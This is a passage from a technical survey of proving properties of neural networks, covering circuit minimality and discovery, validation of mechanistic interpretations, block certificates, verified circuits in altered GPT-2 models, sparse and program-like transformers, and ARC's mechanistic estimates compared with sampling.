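- A *locally minimal* circuit can't lose any single component. In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, removing v₂ alone leaves v₃ uncancelled, and the reverse, but removing both does no harm.
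- A *subset-minimal* circuit contains no smaller circuit that works. Neither v₂ nor v₄ computes x₂ alone, so {v₂, v₄} qualifies.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest components of any faithful circuit in the network. Here that is {v₁}.

(The paper's own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.)

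A search that removes one component at a time can therefore get stuck. In the XOR network, it can remove v₆, but it then can't remove any of the remaining five components on its own. Whatever order it follows, the search ends with five components, although one would be enough.

The simple search gets stuck because adding a component to a faithful circuit can break it. For example, {v₁} is faithful, but {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if this never happens, and prove that the simple search then always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. They also prove that testing for input and patching robustness together is monotonic if the patching neighbourhood includes the input neighbourhood and, for each combination of activations from different inputs, some single input produces that combination.

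The requirement that activations can be combined freely is strong. Even the XOR network fails it, because v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁ and so always have the same value. Components of trained networks are often correlated too, so the guarantee of subset-minimality may not apply to them, though the robustness proofs don't depend on it.

If the test is monotonic, we can also find a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. For example, if removing component a breaks faithfulness, and so does removing b and c together, then a faithful circuit needs a and at least one of b and c, which makes at least two components. Any smallest set of components that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest faithful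 circuit.

On the MNIST network, the researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier runs for each image. The search gave a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits from the simple search were exactly that size, so no smaller faithful circuit existed if the test was monotonic.

### Checking an explanation step by step

A proved CIFAR-10 circuit is a list of filters, and the proof holds whether or not anyone can describe what those filters detect. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions that the description has to meet. The conditions draw on abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The method replaces exact values with coarser ones that are easier to reason about. For example, knowing that one factor is positive and the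 other negative is enough to show that their product is negative.

Palumbo and colleagues write the explanation as a program with as many steps as the network has parts. After each step i, an abstraction map αᵢ translates the network's activations into the program's terms, and a concretisation map γᵢ translates the program's values back into activations. Four axioms then compare the two:

| Axiom | What the program does | What has to match |
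|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs from the input to step i | The network's activations after step i, translated |
| Component equivalence | Runs step i only, starting from the network's translated activations | The network's activations after step i, translated |
| Prefix replaceability | Runs steps 1 to i, and the network does the rest | The network's final output |
| Component replaceability | Runs step i only, and the network does everything else | The network's final output |

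If hᵢ is the network's activation after part i and pᵢ is the program's step i, component equivalence is the condition

Pr[αᵢ(hᵢ) = pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(hᵢ₋₁))] ≥ 1 − ε

for inputs drawn from a fixed source. If the equation held on every input in the declared domain, the program's steps would correctly describe each transition between activations there. The axioms allow exceptions, however, and Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by testing. The prefix axioms are separate because errors that are small in each step can add up over several. Common tests, including the swap tests of causal abstraction, compare only final outputs and so don't check directly that the intermediate steps match.

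Their main case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether 2-SAT problems have a solution. These are like 3-SAT problems, but each clause has two parts instead of three, as in "x₁ or not x₂". Each problem has ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer classifies 99.76 per cent of test problems correctly.

In the proposed explanation, the first layer works as a parser. Its attention head brings the two parts of each clause together at the position of the second part. The second layer's MLP then evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its 512 neurons matter, and each tends to activate when particular assignments satisfy the formula. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so together the neurons can cover all of them. The last step is an "or", so one strongly active neuron is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable".

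The parsing step passed the equivalence test without a single mismatch on 80,000 formulas. The 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is 0.0000374, exactly as the rule of three gives. (This treats "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order had to match, the bound would be 0.849.)

The explanation fitted the evaluating step less well. Palumbo and colleagues tried two kinds of description for the 34 neurons. The simpler kind lists some assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses a decision tree, which also allows an assignment to make the neuron less active. The lists got at least one of the 34 neurons wrong in at most 30.9 per cent of cases, and the trees in at most 18.2 per cent. But when the program replaced the network up to this point, the final answer changed in at most 0.3 per cent of cases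 with the lists and 1.3 per cent with the trees. Someone who tested only outputs would therefore prefer the lists, although they describe the neurons less accurately.

The good agreement on outputs also depends partly on a choice the researchers made in the concretisation map. The map sets every active neuron to 2, although the abstraction map counts any value above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, the bounds on changed answers rise to 13.5 per cent for the lists and 24.9 per cent for the trees.

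They also used the solver Z3 to check whether the neuron descriptions would evaluate every formula of this kind correctly. This checks the program on all inputs. A proof about the network would also need to show that the program and the network agree on all inputs, and the axioms provide only an estimate of that agreement.

The second case study tests an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed with an error bound of 0.000335, but this result depends on what counts as a match between intermediate values. In one step, the researchers treated two values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the error bound was 1. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could have run them all and proved, rather than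 estimated, how often the values matched under whichever definition they chose.

### What a block certificate certifies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proposes machine-checkable certificates for language models. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. For each block of a transformer (an attention part and its MLP), BlockCert builds a substitute and issues a certificate of how closely the two agree. Andric applied it to GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion, all far larger than the networks that Hadad and colleagues verified.

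Each certificate records measurements on a finite set of prompts, so it guarantees much less than its name suggests. GPT-2's baseline test used two prompts. TinyLlama's used four, with a total of 90 tokens, and a harder set of ten had 251. For a block to be certified, its substitute's output must typically be within 0.01 of the original's on at least 94 per cent of the tokens tested. Replacing the block must also hardly affect the model's predictions on tokens that account for at least 90 per cent of its loss (a measure of prediction error). The substitute's output can therefore differ from the original's by more than 0.01 on up to 6 per cent of the tokens tested, and the certificate does not cover other prompts.

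The substitutes don't explain anything either. In all the experiments, each one is a copy of the original block, with the same structure and weights, so the two differ only in how their software does the arithmetic. As one would expect, TinyLlama rebuilt from these copies matched the original model's average performance on the ten prompts almost exactly.

The certificates make the measurements easy to reproduce. Each contains cryptographic fingerprints of the files, so anyone can confirm that they have the same files and repeat the calculation. Andric accurately calls them "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" rather than formal proofs.

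The paper also has a theorem, which Andric proved in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem bounds how errors compound from block to block, much as the crosscoder method does from layer to layer, but it gives each block its own error limit εᵢ and growth factor Lᵢ. Each εᵢ has to hold on every possible input.

The certificates don't establish the theorem's assumptions, because they measure εᵢ only on the chosen prompts. The known limits on Lᵢ are also very loose, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric examined. If the 21 blocks after the first each had a factor of 200,000, the first block's error of 0.002 alone would allow a difference of about 10¹⁰⁸ at the end, while the largest difference measured in the rebuilt model was about 2.

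Andric also used a certificate to document an edit. Shrinking the output of one TinyLlama MLP to about a third made the model refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, while it still answered all 12 harmless ones. Andric counted a response as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase. The certificate can be correct even though the model still fails to refuse the other 9 harmful requests.

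### How hard it is to find a circuit

The CIFAR-10 network's 72 filters form about 5 × 10²¹ possible circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method could avoid searching through so many. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable for plain multilayer perceptrons, and that some remain so even when particular features of the network or the circuit are small. Like the hardness results for verifying ReLU networks, these results concern the worst case and assume standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

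Adolfi and colleagues proved that even finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest can be intractable. For some versions of the problem, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of components of the smallest, or within a fixed multiple of its size. Allowing the method to fail occasionally doesn't help. Adolfi and van Rooij had already reached a similar conclusion about a related task in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023). That task remained hard even after they assumed away many practical obstacles.

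Some weaker goals are still feasible. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only about as many checks as the number of times the network can be halved, so seven are enough for 72 filters. The method of Adolfi and colleagues puts the components in a fixed order and tries removing the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back, until it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. How useful the result is depends on the order. In the XOR network, both directions take two checks, but going from v₁ to v₆ returns the whole network, while going from v₆ to v₁ returns {v₁, v₂, v₃}.

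Researchers can also convert some of the hard versions into well-studied problems with good practical solution methods. For example, finding the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often do it quickly.

Heuristic searches for circuits offer no guarantee, but they work on much larger models. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues give every connection an adjustable strength, then train as many strengths as possible down to zero while keeping the circuit's output close to the model's. In a version of CodeLlama with 13 billion weights, they found circuits that keep fewer than one connection in 2,000 and perform about as well as the full model on test examples.

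A compliance proof can use any faithful circuit that a verifier can handle, even if a heuristic found it and it isn't close to the smallest possible. Proving that the circuit is faithful is harder. In the siamese encoding, the verifier has to reason about the full network as well as the circuit, so this check remains large however few connections the circuit has.

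## Does a network have to be rebuilt before its circuits can be proved?

The one success so far at the size of GPT-2 came from rebuilding part of the network. Somani proved properties of a quotation-mark circuit, but only after removing the network's normalisation and replacing an attention head with a short program. The work is a single-author preprint, and Somani has released the code and the records for each prompt. Somani reported in the May 2026 version that direct verification at this scale was intractable, and avoided the problem in the July version by changing the network. Other researchers train networks to be readable from the start, which usually makes the networks less capable or requires more computation.

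### Four properties of a circuit

Somani proves four properties of a circuit C, using a declared domain D of prompts and a reference program P that returns the right token for each prompt. *Equivalence* means C and P output the same token on every prompt in D. *Invariance* means C outputs the same token on any two prompts in D that differ only in tokens that shouldn't matter, such as the text inside the quotation marks. *Necessity* means cutting any connection in C changes its output token on at least one prompt in D. *Robustness* means C's output token stays the same when every number in the final residual stream shifts by up to a fixed amount ε.

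Equivalence is the property closest to a compliance rule, and it entails invariance if P ignores the irrelevant tokens. Necessity matters more for the explanation because it shows that every connection in the circuit is needed, though a different circuit might still be smaller.

Somani first proved all four for a toy transformer with about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model performs two tasks: closing a quotation mark, and choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs, and their circuits have three and six connections.

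### What obstructs a solver

GPT-2 rescales its vectors before each attention part, each MLP and the unembedding. This step, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 3) and (0, 10) both become (−1, 1). Each output number depends on all the input numbers through a square root and a division, and splitting the problem into cases doesn't make either operation linear.

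Attention is also hard to encode, because it multiplies activations by each other. A head computes a query vector q and a key vector k from the tokens, and the score that one token gives another is

q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + …

If q and k were single numbers that both equalled an unknown x, the score would be x², which stays non-linear however many cases a verifier splits it into. The head then multiplies its attention weights by other activations. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers, so even a small circuit produces a very large non-linear formula.

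Somani made the other components easier to encode, for example by replacing softmax, which uses exponentials, with sparsemax. For two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, sparsemax gives the first a weight of (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, so scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight is linear in the scores between the cut-offs, but computing the scores still requires multiplying queries by keys.

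### Removing LayerNorm

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show that GPT-2 can work without normalisation. They replace the standard deviation with a constant, its average over many tokens. The step is then linear and can be merged into the next layer's weights. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they change one normalisation step at a time and retrain briefly between changes.

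Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, raised its loss on ordinary web text by about 0.03 compared with a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. But on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the altered model's mean loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a tiny fraction of the texts caused nearly all of the difference in means. The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons that help to regulate confidence in the original no longer had any effect.

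The original abstract concludes that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a version for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Baroni and colleagues say only that it isn't essential for comparable performance after training, which fits the evidence better. The failures on The Pile matter for proving that a model follows a rule, because a change that hardly affects average performance can still break the rule on a few inputs.

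Somani used the same method on a GPT-2-sized network that already had sparsemax and simpler neurons. Removing all 25 normalisation steps raised the loss by 0.0087. This figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the comparison is with a network that the earlier changes had already weakened. The final loss was 0.0716 higher than the GPT-2 baseline, which makes perplexity about 7 per cent higher (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better).

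### The search for an exact circuit

Somani then tried to find small circuits in this network by cutting connections and checking whether its decisions changed. For the bracket task, the first circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 fresh ones. Somani added those fresh prompts to the selection set, and the next circuit was right on 255 of another 256. The last round used 768 selection prompts and gave priority to circuits with the largest worst-case margin. The resulting circuit was right on all 512 fresh prompts, but it had 340 connections and kept all 144 of the network's attention heads.

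The quotation-mark circuit was exact in the first two rounds. In the last round it had 17 connections and missed a single prompt.

Both tasks call for the same algorithm, which is to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end, so the difference in circuit size probably reflects how training happened to spread the two behaviours across the network, not how hard they are. High accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that a small correction would make a circuit exact. One bracket circuit was right 99.6 per cent of the time, but the only exact one this search found barely simplified the network.

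Somani then stopped searching and combined the 768 selection prompts and the 512 fresh ones into a declared domain of 1,280 prompts, half with double quotes and half with single. The new aim was to construct a network with a small, exact circuit on that domain, and to claim nothing about other prompts.

### Replacing a head with a program

The selected quotation-mark circuit contained two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0, each labelled by its layer and its index within that layer. For each head, software searched for a simple program that computes where to attend using only the tokens' identities and positions, without query-key products. Such a program might, for example, attend to the most recent opening quotation mark.

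With the programs installed, the network got 23 of the 1,280 prompts wrong. Somani first tried to fix this by retraining all of the network's weights. After some failed attempts, the retrained network got every prompt right, but deleting both programs didn't change any of its decisions, so the right answers were reaching the output by some other route.

A test on the original network explained why. With both heads switched off, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The network already had a backup route, and retraining extended it to the other 24 prompts. Switching off the whole selected circuit left only 710 right answers, when guessing would give about 640.

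Somani's solution was to train only the weights that carry the program heads' output to the rest of the network, and freeze all the others. Switching those heads off removes everything the training changed, and what remains is the same as it was before training. So the training can't have built a new detour, and no experiment is needed to show this. After this step, the network and its circuit were both right on all 1,280 prompts, and perplexity had risen from 24.7 to 25.6.

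Head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 7.11, and from the head to the scores of the two quotation marks. This is roughly the mechanism that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse network.

Verifying all four properties on the 1,280 prompts took 66.61 seconds. With the older encoding, writing out a single prompt as constraints took about 494 seconds, so writing out all 1,280 would have taken about a week.

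### Is this more than exhaustive testing?

Solver search took no measurable part of the 66.61 seconds because fixing the prompt leaves nothing to search for. The program then determines where the head attends, and exact arithmetic determines which side of zero each neuron's input falls on, so only a calculation with fractions remains. The equivalence result is therefore an exhaustive test of the circuit, done without rounding. Somani accepts that running a list of prompts is enough to compare decisions on them.

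The invariance and necessity results also come from comparing answers on listed prompts. Cutting any one of the three connections changed the answers to 640 prompts, which were all the prompts with one of the two kinds of quotation mark.

Robustness does go beyond testing. Suppose the right mark's score leads the wrong one's by m. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, so the lead is too, with some weights w₁, w₂ and so on. If every number shifts by at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The choice is safe as long as

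ε < m / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

For instance, if the lead is 0.3 and the sizes of the weights add up to 20, the limit is 0.015. Across the 1,280 prompts, the limits ranged from about 0.015 to 0.036. Each limit covers infinitely many vectors. The formula is this simple only because there is no normalisation between the residual stream and the scores.

This protects the result against small numerical errors in the final vector, but gives little assurance that it holds for new prompts. A different prompt can move the final vector much further than 0.015, and most of the vectors within that distance don't come from any prompt. The solver also found a failure outside D, on a very short artificial input left over from an earlier test set with a maximum length of three. Somani keeps this failure on record to show the limit of the claim.

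Running the altered network is a more direct way to check that it obeys the rule on those 1,280 prompts than proving something about its circuit. The run tests the whole network, including the backup route, and all 1,280 answers were right. A proof would be more valuable if it covered a domain too large to list, which might be possible with a head like this one. If the head's program always picked out a single opening mark, the circuit's choice would depend only on that token and its position, and a few thousand cases could cover every prompt that fits in GPT-2's context window. Nobody has shown that the program does this, and the artificial counterexample means that it can't do so for all inputs.

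In a separate experiment, Somani left a sparse quotation-mark circuit unaltered and trained a small ReLU network to imitate it. A candidate program for explaining the circuit matched every example used to choose it, but the solver's formal check found a three-symbol input on which the program was wrong. Given a double quote between two exclamation marks, the circuit and its imitation chose the single quote, while the program chose the double.

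### Training networks to be sparse

Gao and colleagues rebuild more of the network, and they do it during training instead of afterwards. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The circuits for their 20 small Python tasks are about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

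A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability, both to train and to run. The researchers have not got beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

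A readable circuit can show where to look for a violation, though it is not a proof. In one sparse model, the circuit for closing nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. The average for two open brackets falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the model would close a long enough nested list like a flat one. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused the opposite mistake.

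### Networks that can be read as programs

Some networks are built to correspond to code. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes compilers that turn a program in RASP, the language family that includes Boolean RASP, into the weights of a transformer. It also describes a training method that allows only weights that correspond to a valid RASP program.

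Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, train a "Discrete Transformer" whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers, each with its own meaning. Its attention heads learn to copy one number from one earlier position, and each of its tiny MLPs usually reads only two numbers. Software then works out which position each head copies from and fits a formula to each MLP. For the task of reporting whether the last two bits differ, the result simplifies to

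y = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. The extracted programs scored 100 per cent on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. They scored 98 per cent on checking balanced brackets and only 2 per cent on a simulation of magnetism. Zhang and colleagues say that they deliberately gave up some of what a transformer can compute. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the text gets longer.

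One can also start from a small transformer trained in the normal way. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, prove that any GPT-2-style network translates exactly into a form of RASP if its normalisation is linear. The translation is exponentially long. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. When they cut the parts that made little difference, three lines remained, which count how often each character appears and favour the most common one.

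Unlike the long program, the short one need not be exact. Huang and colleagues count it as faithful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of randomly sampled inputs. By that standard, they recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the networks still worked on texts longer than those in training, and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. They recovered none for the six tasks and languages on which the networks failed on longer texts. They think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple program, though parts of one might.

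Programs can also imitate attention heads in much larger models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict from the text alone where a head attends. They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention pattern. For example, if a head splits its attention 80 to 20 between two tokens, a program that puts everything on the first scores 67 per cent. The best programs averaged 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 79 per cent for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average.

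Many of the replaced heads were doing very little to begin with. In GPT-2, deleting the same heads instead of replacing them gave nearly the same results on question-answering tests until about half of them were gone. Hayes and colleagues also measured only average performance, which is not enough for a compliance proof.

The approaches differ widely in what they cost and how far they have got:

| Change | Largest scale so far | Cost |
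|---|---|---|
| Remove LayerNorm | 1.5 billion weights | Loss up by about 0.03 on web text, overconfidence, severe errors on a few texts |
| Remove LayerNorm and replace one head with a program, then verify the circuit | The smallest GPT-2 | Perplexity up from 24.7 to 25.6 for the program, after a 7 per cent rise from earlier changes |
| Force most weights to zero | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
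| Train a Discrete Transformer | Small networks on algorithmic tasks | Some computations need many more layers |
| Decompile an ordinary transformer | Four layers, artificial tasks | Normalisation must be linear, and short programs may match only 90 per cent of the time |
| Replace a quarter of the heads with programs | 3 billion weights | Perplexity up by 16 per cent or more |

### What a proof about the altered network says about the original

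Strictly speaking, the theorem about the altered network proves nothing about the original. Somani does not claim that the original network's attention works like the program, or that the original contains a three-connection circuit. To extend the theorem to the original, someone would have to show that both networks make the same choice on every prompt in D. For a list of 1,280 prompts, they could run both networks, but they could just as well test the original directly. For a domain too large to list, the comparison would have to handle the normalisation and query-key products that the alterations removed.

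The theorem correctly describes the verified circuit, but even in the altered network, the final decision depends on that circuit for only 24 of the 1,280 prompts. With the program heads switched off, the network still gets the other 1,256 right, exactly as before.

Counterexamples transfer much more easily than proofs, because running the original model once is enough to confirm one. When Gao and colleagues tried their long nested lists on ordinary models of similar ability, those models made the same mistake. The researchers have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to the one for a single quote and translated the change, which made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quote. This is good evidence that the two models store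 the type of quote in related ways, but the bridge is a trained approximation, so a proof about the sparse model doesn't apply to the ordinary one without a bound on the bridge's errors.

The original network doesn't matter if people use the altered one instead, as they could with Max Tegmark's verified addition program. The practical questions are then how much capability the changes remove and how many rules they can cover. So far Somani has one rule and one circuit at GPT-2's size, and hasn't built the equivalent for brackets. The proof doesn't encode the frozen part of the network, so the method might also work on ordinary models with softmax attention, but this is untested. The method also requires someone to find a simple program that does what the selected head does, and nobody knows how often one exists for behaviour more complicated than matching punctuation.

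## Is there a useful guarantee between sampling and proof?

Such a guarantee may be possible, but so far it exists mainly for untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tries to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights, without relying on sample runs or allowing for the worst case. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate. ARC's methods beat sampling on wide networks with random weights, but on trained networks they have matched it only on those with 32 weights or fewer.

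### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The motivating example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone studies the program and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also that each condition holds for one prompt in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

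10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about a million samples each. Otherwise, they have to sample until a catastrophe occurs, which takes about 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 30 years at a billion runs per second.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If all three held together once in a billion prompts, three million samples would almost certainly miss every such prompt, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. So the evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the network and the program.

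ARC doesn't expect people to understand that structure in a real model. It imagines an algorithm that would produce the estimate from a formal-language explanation, perhaps one as long as the network and just as unreadable.

### Heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument derives a best guess by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but treating them as random gives that estimate. If someone discovered a pattern in the digits, the estimate would have to change.

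Mean propagation is a simple heuristic argument for circuits and networks. It calculates the average of each part from the averages of the parts before it, as if they were independent. Take the circuit

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃),

where each input is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Each bracket is 1 a quarter of the time, so mean propagation gives ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 for the whole circuit. The true figure is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1. Mean propagation misses that both brackets use x₂.

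Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of quantities vary together. For any two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov[X, Y],

where E is the average and Cov the covariance. The two brackets share only x₂, which has a variance of ¼, so their covariance is ½ × ½ × ¼ = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/8, the correct answer.

Covariance propagation treats the activations in each layer of a neural network as if they followed a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). It uses the means and covariances of one layer to calculate those of the next. The result is usually an approximation. For example, if x follows a standard normal distribution, h = ReLU(x) is never negative, so ReLU(−h) is always 0. Covariance propagation replaces h with a normal variable of the same mean and variance, which is sometimes negative, so it estimates the average of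 ReLU(−h) at about 0.09.

### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues had no fixed rule for weighing the length of a proof against the tightness of its bound. ARC's way of scoring a heuristic argument measures both sides in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". The inputs can be set in 256 ways, so without an explanation, the result is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise.

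The circuit has two halves joined by a final OR gate. Specifying that this gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs true three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. This crude explanation brings the total down to about 107 bits.

Every AND gate in one half also corresponds to an OR gate in the other, and the NOT gates follow a regular pattern too. Checking these matches adds another 22 bits and shows that one half is the exact negation of the other. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

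In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but in other cases it may not be. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random. ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, with both measured in bits.

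### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. To state it, let M_θ be a network with weights θ that turns a string x of n random bits into a number, and let π be an explanation whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. ARC first states the principle as follows. For every kind of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, such that for any tolerance ε the estimator is mechanistic and satisfies

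running time of G = O((1/ε²) × time for one run of M_θ),

(G − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].

The O allows for a constant factor, and Var is the variance. Both limits come from sampling, because averaging 1/ε² random runs takes about that long and has that expected squared error. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs. If the network answers 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the estimator's root-mean-square error must be at most 0.005.

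This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, chosen at random after π is fixed, and requires the error to be small only on average over c. A short explanation can't list the answer for every c, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Loosely, a mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of the programme, the researcher Mike Winer gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

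Suppose a simple heuristic argument suggests that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. It should keep the estimate of 0 for the untested inputs because nothing in the network's structure indicates that their outputs are also 1.

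If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic answer is badly wrong and sampling is right. ARC responds that a network can't output 1 every time by accident, so there must be a short explanation, and the estimator will give the right answer when given it.

The same reasoning applies to smaller discrepancies. Suppose mean propagation estimates that a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The discrepancy may arise because different gates share inputs, as in the circuit above, and π can include this fact. Or it may arise because only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case π lists the bits that matter, and the estimator runs all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it assumes the rest average 0.5,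 and its error will be somewhat smaller than that of 512 random samples.

Because of cases like this, ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case. It hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's earlier experiments used language models. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers produce a particular token when the rate is too low to measure by sampling. One of their methods searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the bias the search introduces. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extends it into the tail. According to Hilton, methods that use the network's internals beat ordinary sampling. The team then moved to simpler networks, where it could hope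 to prove results.

The main result so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights over normally distributed inputs. Their method uses the weights of the particular network but never runs it.

The method extends covariance propagation by also tracking higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The highest order tracked, K, determines how precise the estimate is and how much computation it takes.

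Width helps because different neurons in a wide random network are nearly uncorrelated. If the inputs to two neurons follow a joint bell curve and have covariance r, the covariance of their outputs is a sum of the form

a₁r + a₂r² + a₃r³ + …,

where the coefficients depend on the activation function and on each neuron's own mean and variance. With n neurons in a layer, r is typically of the order of 1/√n. For n = 256 that is 1/16, and the next powers are 1/256 and 1/4,096, so the method can drop the later terms at little cost. A neuron's covariance with itself isn't small, so the method needs a separate correction for repeated neurons. Without the corrections for such terms, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

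Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²). Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with width, as long as ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLU.

They tested networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples to find each network's true average. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The programs often take longer than sampling when run on a computer, because nobody has optimised them for the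 hardware.

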